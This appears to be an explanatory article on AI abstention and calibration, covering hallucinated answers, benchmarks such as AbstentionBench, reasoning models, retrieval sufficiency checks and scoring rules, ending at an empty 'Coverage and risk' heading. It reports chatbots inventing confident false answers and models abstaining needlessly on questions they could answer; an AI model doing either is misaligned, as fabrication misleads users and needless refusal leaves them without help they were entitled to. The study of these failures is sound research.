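# When AI systems should say "I don't know": abstention, calibration and advice across many fields

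## What "I don't know" can mean when an AI system says it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in every field, and they often give a confident false answer where a careful adviser would say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", and all three invented an answer. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, began with "Of course!" and then gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

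PGGB does have real meanings. In genetics, it stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024), in *Building pangenome graphs*, developed to compare many genomes without treating any one as the standard. In British film and television, it stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. An adviser who had never seen the abbreviation should have said so, and one who knew both meanings should have asked where the user had found it. ChatGPT came closest by saying that the meaning depends on context, but it then made up a meaning.

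People now consult language models about law, medicine, tax and abbreviations. A model used this way, with or without web search, is a broad-knowledge system, meaning one that answers questions from any field. How it could come to say "I don't know" depends on how it produces answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems in stages. The first big stage is pretraining. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, the exercise is to predict the next word. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the words that really did follow become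 more probable. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write, the program produces a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes the first raw chatbot as just this loop.

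A raw model continuing the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" will spell the month correctly because correct spelling is common throughout its training text, but it may well make up the date because his birthday may not appear there at all. The words "I don't know" are one more possible continuation, and the model produces them only where training has made them likely.

Developers then refine the raw model in post-training. They train it on examples of good replies and reward replies that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that a program confirms are correct. One aim of this stage is to make the model invent fewer facts, but a reward scheme that gives no credit for "I don't know" works against this.

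Many current systems also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line, giving the reader no sign of doubt. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps gave it a chance to reject a bad candidate, but they don't guarantee a correct answer, since reasoning systems also produce chains that wander or repeat themselves.

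People usually use a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access. Without search, the model answers from what its weights retain from training, loosely called its memory. With search, the system also fetches pages for the model to draw on, which changes the mistakes it can make. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an earlier survey's distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model was given. A chatbot that invents a meaning for PGGB makes a factuality error. If it finds the genetics paper but misreports what the software does, it makes a faithfulness error.

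Kalai and colleagues leave it unclear whether the three chatbots could search the web, which would probably have let them find a real meaning. Search reduces the number of questions that call for "I don't know" but doesn't eliminate them, because some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, aren't on any page.

### Abstaining, hedging, asking, referring, refusing

In an abstention, the system declines to answer because it does not know or because the question as asked has no answer. For example, a system asked about PGGB could say, "I don't know what PGGB stands for." A hedged answer makes a claim but adds words or numbers that express doubt, such as "It may be the PanGenome Graph Builder; I'd give that a 60% chance." Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer gives the user something to act on, but the user has to decide how far to trust it.

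The border between them is not sharp. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, classes responses such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention.

A system can ask a clarifying question, such as "Did you come across it in a genetics paper, or somewhere else?", when it could answer if it had a missing fact. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, tells them to ask such questions as appropriate. It also lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from errors such as wrong medication dosages.

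A referral sends the user to a person or source better placed to answer, as in "I can't tell from the letters alone, but whoever wrote the document will know." How useful it is depends on where it sends the user. If a system attaches "Ask a professional" to every medical question, the user can't tell which ones it could have handled. Wen and colleagues argue that an abstention should lead, where possible, to a further question or search rather than end the conversation.

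A refusal, such as "I won't help you get into someone else's account", is based on a policy or a likely harm, and the model may well be able to produce the instructions. There is no reason to refuse the question about PGGB.

Tests of language models mostly ignore these differences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, counts any reply without a specific answer as an abstention, so a useful clarifying question gets the same score as a bare "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use the same three categories (correct, incorrect and abstain) and call the scheme deliberately simple.

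### Grounds for declining: the query, the model, human values

Wen and colleagues define abstention more broadly, as refusal to answer for any reason, and group the reasons by whether they concern the query, the model or human values. "What causes the symptoms?" is a problem with the query because it doesn't specify the symptoms, so medical knowledge alone can't answer it. "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" has an answer, but a model may have learned little about him, so the problem is in the model. The survey places "Can you promise to keep my secrets?", which treats the program as a person, under human values, along with requests whose answers could endanger someone's safety or privacy.

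The survey formalizes this with three functions that each return a number between 0 and 1. For a query x and a draft reply y, a(x) measures how answerable the query is, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in the draft, and h measures how well the query and the draft accord with human values. The system checks the query, drafts a reply and then checks the draft. It abstains fully if any of the numbers is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule M combines them into a degree of partial abstention. The designer chooses M, which could be a weighted average or a set of cut-offs.

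The scheme's merit is that high confidence can't make a system answer an unanswerable question. Even if a model is 95% sure of its account of "the symptoms", a(x) = 0 still stops it from answering. This protection can fail when a(x) is slightly above zero, however. If a(x) = 0.05 and the other two numbers are both 1, the plain average of all three is 0.68, and the system would lean towards answering a question that is almost unanswerable. Cut-offs avoid this, but someone has to set them.

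The survey's broad definition also mixes refusals with admissions of ignorance. It counts five kinds of wording as abstention: declining to assist, disputing the query, laying out several views without choosing one, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and pleading lack of knowledge. Only some of these tell the user anything about the limits of what the system knows. Counting them together will make a model with strict safety rules appear to acknowledge those limits more often than it does. The survey notes that answerability and human values are hard to express as model confidence, which is a good reason to count refusals separately. Abstaining for lack of knowledge requires an estimate of the chance of being right, whereas refusing is a judgement about policy.

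### Two ways to fail

A system that gets that estimate wrong can hallucinate or abstain needlessly. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, like the three expansions of PGGB. Telling a model to abstain is not enough to prevent it. *Why language models hallucinate*, a research preprint with the same title as OpenAI's article, describes a prompt that asked for Kalai's birthday only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none in the right season. Needless abstention is declining a question that the system would have answered correctly.

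Either failure is easy to eliminate if the other doesn't matter. A model that only outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, as Horokh and Rizzo point out, but it is also useless.

Suppose 100 people each ask a model a trivia question, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice-president. The model has an 80% chance of being right on each question and gives no sign of which 20 it will get wrong. If it answers them all, 20 people get a wrong answer, while declining them all misleads nobody but leaves 80 people without a correct answer. Declining half of them at random removes 10 errors and 40 right answers. For a quiz, answering everything is plainly the better policy.

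Suppose the odds are the same but the question is how much fever medicine a small child may take. Answering every time would give 20 wrong doses in a hundred, which is intolerable. But abstaining every time would be needless in the other 80 cases, and some of those parents will guess or wait until morning. The wording of a question may not reveal its stakes. Horokh and Rizzo observe that a wrong birthday may be harmless in one setting but harmful in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

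A system can make fewer errors while answering the same share of questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this happens only if the model produces fewer wrong answers or the system gets better at withholding wrong answers rather than right ones. Real methods still withhold some right answers and let some wrong ones through.

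How much caution costs varies a great deal. OpenAI compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The cautious model here was only two percentage points less accurate, and its error rate was 49 points lower. However, these are different models, and the cautious one was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy within single models, using the 4,326 questions of the same test. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%, a loss of roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones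 avoided.

Abstention lost more right answers in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question included the option "I abstain from answering" and was posed twice, once with the right option listed and once with a false one in its place. With the right option present, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions. OpenAI's Astra abstained on 63%, and the company's earlier 5.6 Sol on 0.2%. Rough arithmetic from the published rates suggests that Astra picked the right option on about 34% of these questions and a wrong one on 3%, while Sol was right on about 58% and wrong on 42%. If Astra could have matched Sol by answering everything, then on at least 24 of every 100 questions it abstained when it could have picked the right option. But when the right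 option was missing, Sol chose a false one 98% of the time, compared with 26% for Astra.

The 63% figure overstates needless abstention, because Astra would have got some of the declined questions wrong. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some may be faulty, and declining those may have been the better response.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the user would otherwise do. A parent with a feverish child may be able to ring a paediatrician, or may have only a neighbour to ask, and the same chatbot can look reckless compared with the paediatrician and useful compared with the neighbour. So anyone judging a machine's advice must first decide whom to compare it with. A good record in one field also doesn't show that a system will give good advice in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems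 "jagged", meaning that they are strong on difficult examinations and weak at some basic tasks. This unevenness matters because people ask these systems about all sorts of fields.

It is difficult to measure how well a model chooses when to decline. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first hallucinates less and the second gives more correct answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to decline. Developers must also decide whether to train the model itself to make that choice or to use separate software that withholds an answer when confidence in it is low.

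## Questions that should not be answered as asked

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user whether to look elsewhere, reword the question or give up. The best next step depends on why the system can't answer, and five reasons are common.

### Five reasons for not answering

A model may not know an answer that is recorded elsewhere. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a joke that someone deleted from Wikipedia's dragon page on a leap day before 2008. The page's edit history should contain the joke, so a useful reply would say that the model doesn't know and point the user to the history. A system with web access should check the history itself.

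Sometimes nobody knows the answer to a question. If a user asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, the system should say that the organisers haven't chosen one yet. Searching further would only waste the user's time.

A question may leave out something the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the system should ask for it, as a vet would. Sometimes it is unclear what the user means. Someone who asks when "we" last missed the NCAA tournament has to say which team they mean.

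A question may rest on a false premise. If a user asks "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?", the system should say that Mark Twain wrote it, because "I don't know" would leave the user's mistake uncorrected. OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. It also dated the American publication to June 1938, before the year it gave for the book's completion.

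Finally, the documents the system is given may not settle the question. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) imagine a system asked who runs P&G, using passages that discuss the company's products and partnerships but never name its chief executive. The system should say that the passages don't name one. Whether it should then offer a name from memory depends on the job. Someone with a casual question may welcome a name marked as unconfirmed, but a lawyer asking what a contract provides needs to know only what is in the contract.

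### Gaps in the model and gaps in the question

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand.

The deleted joke is clearly an epistemic gap. A model could learn all of veterinary medicine and still not know the dog's weight, so uncertainty about the dose is aleatoric only if the term is broadened to cover uncertainty that lies in the question or the world. The owner can remove this uncertainty in one sentence, which no one can do for the coin toss. The 2050 Olympics also fit the broader term, since the decision has not been made yet. An unsolved mathematical problem fits badly, because its answer is already fixed even though nobody knows it. The Orwell question involves no uncertainty,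 because a well-informed model should be sure that the premise is false. In the P&G case, the gap is in the evidence, and the model may know the answer anyway.

Ren and colleagues use a more practical pair of terms, data uncertainty and model uncertainty. In the first case, a question has no unique objective answer because it is ambiguous or lacks information, and the model should ask a clarifying question. In the second, the question has such an answer but the model can't reach it unaided, so it should use a tool such as web search. A question that one model can answer can therefore be "model-uncertain" for a weaker one.

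They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, without search, and told each model either to answer or to output one of two labels: "data uncertainty" if the question was defective, or "model uncertainty" if the model lacked the knowledge to answer it. They scored each label with an F1 score, which is high only if a model applies the label to most of the questions it fits and to few others. On questions of knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was much better at identifying defective questions than questions it couldn't answer, scoring 72% for data uncertainty but only 29% for model uncertainty.

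The models confused limits in their own ability with flaws in the question, and vice versa. When they couldn't recall the deleted joke, they often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". Another problem asked for a total number of chocolates but gave Marissa's output only as a fraction of Ruiz's, which was not given either. Models often introduced symbols for the missing figures, then reported that they lacked the ability to solve for them. These mistakes matter when the system acts on them. Calling a clear question vague makes the user reword it needlessly, and treating a missing number as the model's own failing may start a search for a figure that no page contains.

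### What AbstentionBench measured

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, is a much broader test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. Most of the datasets already existed, but the team made three of them by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, which left questions such as "How many bolts in total does it take?"

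Replies can express doubt in many ways, so the team had another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge whether each one abstained. They defined abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification, correcting a premise, setting out several views, and giving an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. The judge saw the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain. This may have influenced it in doubtful cases, although its instructions warned that the label could be wrong. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies from two models. With that much error in the judging, differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

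The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 71%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 69%. Model size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Most models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

The type of question mattered more. Kirichenko and colleagues give a numerical breakdown for the smallest Llama:

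| Type of question | Share on which Llama 3.1 8B abstained |
|---|---|
| Answer may have changed since training | 95% |
| User's intent unclear | 82% |
| Answer unknown to anyone | 79% |
| Subjective | 73% |
| Context missing | 69% |
| False premise | 53% |

Qwen 2.5 32B also had trouble with missing context, false premises and subjective questions, though one small model can't represent all models. The worst results came from MediQ, a medical dataset from which the team had removed the patient's details. Recall fell to nearly zero, which is alarming for a system that gives health advice. However, MediQ is multiple-choice, and a list of options may encourage a model to pick one. Format can also have the opposite effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option led models to abstain on problems they could solve.

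### Whether training for reasoning makes it worse

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models were worse at detecting missing information than the ordinary models they were built from, despite working through problems step by step. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average drop was 24 percentage points, which later papers often cite as 24%.

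In its transcript for the question about bolts, s1.1 made up an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. Given a problem about a sliding ladder, it wrote that the problem didn't state the ladder's length, tried several lengths and then chose one of the four options anyway. When s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its recall on unanswerable ones fell or did not improve.

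Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards verifiably correct answers biases models towards definite replies, but their evidence is modest. In Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training, the stage with such rewards lowered average recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, close to GPT-4o, and raising its "reasoning effort" had no consistent effect. So the 24-point figure is based on two pairs of models that are now old.

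Tests from 2026 support a narrower version of the finding. Ren and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 with and without a thinking mode. By their published scores, thinking made all five models worse at identifying the source of their uncertainty on mathematical tasks, but made four of them slightly or clearly better at it on knowledge tasks. The decline was starkest in the largest model, whose score for recognising its own limits on mathematics fell from 85% to 0%, although its accuracy barely changed. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn to assume there is a solution, so they attribute their failures to the question.

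*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compares reasoning models with their ordinary versions, and finds a wider gap between how well the reasoning models answer and how well they abstain. Some of the difference could come from better answers rather than worse abstention. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The effects look smaller outside mathematics. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that thinking made Qwen models only slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests questions about a robot's surroundings, and finds that thinking helped the smallest models slightly and made the larger ones worse.

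Reasoning models often write out the relevant doubt before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final replies. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such expressions to halt a model when phrases like "impossible to determine" accumulate. Part of the problem, then, is that these models can detect that information is missing and still answer as if it weren't.

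Current models are only slightly more likely to abstain when a question's options don't include the right answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight models on Arctic science and found that replacing the right option with a false one raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points. Abstention changed most for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra, by about 11 points each, and only their changes were statistically clear. Abstention rates differed much more between models, so a model's general readiness to abstain mattered more than whether the right answer was available.

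Instructions can change that readiness a lot. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images and documents. A strongly worded instruction about abstaining raised GPT-5's abstention rate on unanswerable questions in one dataset from 5% to 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1% to 42%, though both models still answered most of them. A low abstention rate therefore reflects the instructions as well as the model, and a benchmark that uses one prompt can't separate their effects.

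### When the documents fall short

A system that searches the web also has to judge whether what it found is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it while the system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

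Models abstained less when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is intended, since a document that contains the answer should turn an abstention into a correct reply. But when the context was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that merely having related text may raise a model's confidence.

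Withholding the answer whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers, because the models in the study were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes what they had learned in training supplied the answer or filled a gap in the documents, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no and a guess had an even chance of being right.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a newer model, GPT-5.1. FaithEval, one of their datasets, pairs questions with passages that don't support an answer. GPT-5.1 abstained on only 5% of these, and adding Joren and colleagues' sufficiency check raised the figure to 71%. On MIRAGE, a collection of general questions, GPT-5.1 alone got 91% right. With the check, the system abstained half the time and its accuracy fell to 45%.

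Their alternative tests whether an answer comes from the passages. The program replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones, keeps every relationship the same, and runs the question through the model again. If the passages name P&G's chief executive, the new answer should be that person's invented name, which the program can translate back. If the model was instead relying on facts about P&G from its training, it can't use them to answer about an invented company, so the two answers are likely to disagree. The program makes three such versions and by default requires at least two to match the original answer. With this check, GPT-5.1 abstained on 70% of the FaithEval questions but only 0.5% of MIRAGE, a far better tradeoff than with the sufficiency check. An answer can still pass, however, if it follows faithfully from a passage that is wrong.

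### Two hard cases

Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Kirichenko and colleagues group controversial questions with subjective ones, whose answers depend on a person's viewpoint, but the effect on employment is a matter of fact even if the evidence is unsettled. The minimum wage question is also underspecified, since the effect may depend on how large the increase is and where it happens. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

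A good adviser would respond to a contested question by describing the main positions, how expert opinion divides and what evidence is in dispute, rather than by saying "I don't know" or "It depends what you mean". This description is itself an answer and can be wrong, since a model may invent a controversy or miss one. AbstentionBench can't detect these errors because its judge gives credit for setting out multiple perspectives whether or not they are accurately weighted. A reply that presents a fringe theory as equal to a near-consensus would pass as easily as a careful account of a real dispute.

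The other hard case is a question whose answer changed after training ended. To find examples, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 editions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions. If an answer had changed between editions, they counted the question as unanswerable for every model they tested. The gap is epistemic, but it is hard for the model to detect because it has learned an answer that used to be correct. On this dataset, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less.

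The smallest Llama's 95% on outdated questions may overstate how close the problem is to being solved, because the wording of some of those questions signals that the answer may change. One asks for the "current" audience score of a television series' most recent season. "Who is the CEO of P&G?" has no such signal, although its answer also changes from time to time.

A model can also mistake a recent event for an error in the question. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions whose reference answers come from web pages published after a cut-off date. Without retrieved documents, models denied the premise in 32% of their replies to the unanswerable questions. Correcting the user is right in the Orwell and "Tom Sawyer" example, but here the model would be telling someone who has read the news that the event didn't happen. A better approach is to give the latest answer the model knows, with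 its date, and then check for a newer one. Retrieval cut the premise denials to 14%, but a search can also return an old page. A page that names P&G's previous chief executive would count as sufficient context, so the system also has to check the date.

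## Calibration, discrimination and the threshold for answering

A system may answer incorrectly even when a question is clear, current and answerable. To decide whether to answer, the system needs an estimate, called its confidence, of the chance that its answer is right, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. This number might come from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, or the model might state it when asked. Either way, someone has to check such estimates against a record of right and wrong answers before relying on them.

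### Calibration

Meteorologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they forecast rain as a probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes the check. Take all the days on which a forecaster put the chance of rain close to some value ω, such as 30%, and find the proportion p of those days on which it rained. If p equals ω for every value the forecaster uses, he is well calibrated. For a language model, the event is a correct answer instead of rain, and the condition is:

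P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value c that the model gives

In words, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right.

Imagine two models that answer the same 100 questions:

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| A | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| A | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| B | 67% | 100 | 67 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, and each gets 67 questions right. But A's confidence separates fairly safe answers from poor ones, while B's is the same for every answer. Dawid notes that a forecaster could be calibrated like B by giving the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

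Real confidences are rarely this tidy. A model may give 100 answers 100 slightly different values, so evaluators sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with larger bins counting for more. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, write it as:

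ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |c̄ᵢ − v̄ᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i, n is the total, c̄ᵢ is the average confidence in the bin and v̄ᵢ is the share of its answers that are right. With one bin for each confidence level, A and B both have an ECE of 0. If A had given 80% confidence to the 30 answers in its middle group, of which 60% are right, its ECE would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

That sort of error can often be corrected. If it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, listeners can read "30%" as "20%". Hao and colleagues made a similar correction to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They passed the raw scores through an S-shaped function and fitted its two adjustable numbers on one set of questions. On a separate set, the ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.09, which still left an average gap of nine percentage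 points.

A forecaster can't tell whether he is miscalibrated by consulting his own probabilities. Dawid proved that anyone whose forecasts obey the laws of probability, and who takes each day's outcome into account, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the actual temperature is higher on 80% of days. His own probabilities still imply that the next day is an even bet. Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory that rational beliefs only have to obey the laws of probability. It is also a good reason to test a model by comparing its confidence with outcomes rather than asking it whether its confidence is sound.

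### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones lie above it. The area has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

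AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋)

Here c₊ is the confidence in the right answer and c₋ is the confidence in the wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking no better than chance gives 0.5.

Model A has 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which make 2,211 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,548 pairs, and the two tie in 505. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,548 + 252.5) / 2,211, or about 0.81. Every pair ties for model B, so its AUROC is 0.5.

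The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If A gave 80% to its middle group instead of 60%, its calibration would suffer but its AUROC would still be 0.81. B is perfectly calibrated, but its ranking is useless. A test that reports only calibration or only AUROC can therefore miss a serious fault.

The Brier score is sensitive to both. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In the form now common for events that either happen or don't, the score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

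Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

The outcome oᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. (Brier added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

To see why honesty pays, suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model gives confidence c. The expected score is then:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

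The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating the chance. It is zero only when c = q, so a forecaster who says 100% when he believes 80% worsens his expected score. The second term does not depend on c. It is small when q is near 0 or 1 and largest when q is one half.

Model A scores 0.149 and B scores 0.221. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, so the whole difference comes from A's better sorting. Brier warned that close agreement between forecasts and frequencies is not enough to make forecasts useful, and that the most useful ones generally lie near the extremes. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. On his scale the forecaster scored 0.19, while saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42.

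### When an answer is worth giving

Knowing that an answer has a 60% chance of being right doesn't settle whether to give it. That also depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

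Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means p > (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so:

answer when p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. Later papers often state it in terms of costs. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong answer has a cost of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c, and the system should reject when its highest probability is at most 1 − c. The two versions agree if c = 1/(1 + L). For example, an error penalty of L = 3 gives a rejection cost of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.75. The cost can also vary from case to case, so the same system could apply a low threshold to trivia and a high one to drug doses.

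The following table gives the threshold for four penalties, with the total scores of the two models:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | A answers its surest 50 | A answers its surest 80 | A answers all 100 | B answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 63 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30 | 12 | −32 | −32 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | −90 | −230 | −230 |

With no penalty, both models should answer everything, because wrong answers don't lower the score. At L = 1, A does best by dropping its weakest group, while B, which is equally confident on every question, should still answer them all. At L = 3, A scores 45 − 3 × 5 = 30 if it answers only the group it is most confident about, and −32 if it answers everything. B's confidence of 67% is below the 75% threshold on every question, so it does best by abstaining throughout, which scores 0. At L = 9, A scores 0 even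 if it answers only its most confident group.

B could withhold some answers at random, but at L = 3 each answer it gave would lose about a third of a point on average. Because B has only one confidence level, it should answer every question when the penalty is below about 2 and none when it is higher.

The formula can be rearranged as L = t/(1 − t) to check published thresholds. OpenAI's preprint *Why language models hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the correct penalty is 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

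*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. At t = 0.75, a model that always abstains gets 75 points on 100 questions. Model A answers only the 50 questions it is surest about and gets 82.5, with 45 points from right answers and 37.5 from abstentions. Its lead of 7.5 points represents the same performance as the 30 points in the table, multiplied by 1 − t. A small lead at a high threshold may therefore be due more to the scale than to the model.

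Moon points out a consequence that is easy to test. If a model's beliefs stay the same, raising the threshold can never make it answer more questions, and it can never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. A model that breaks this pattern isn't applying the rule, whatever its overall rate of abstention. (Whether models obey a penalty stated in the prompt is a separate question about how to design tests.)

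A beats or equals B at every penalty because A is at least as refined as B, in the sense DeGroot (1987) defines in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*. One calibrated expert is at least as refined as another if adding noise to the first expert's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical pattern as the second's. Anyone could turn A's forecasts into B's by ignoring them and saying "67%" every time. DeGroot explains that a person offered one of the two forecasts should prefer the more refined expert's, whatever the decision. His scale runs from a forecaster who repeats what the listener already believed to a perfect one who only says 0 or 1 and is always right, and both are well calibrated.

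Some pairs of experts can't be ranked this way. Suppose model C gives 12 answers with 100% confidence and gets them all right, then gives 88 answers with 62.5% confidence and gets 55 right. It is perfectly calibrated and also gets 67 right in total. At L = 1, its best score is 34, compared with A's 46. At L = 9, C scores 12 by answering only where it is certain, while A's best score is 0. C is therefore the better adviser when errors are penalized very heavily, even though its AUROC is only about 0.59, well below A's 0.81.

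### Coverage and risk

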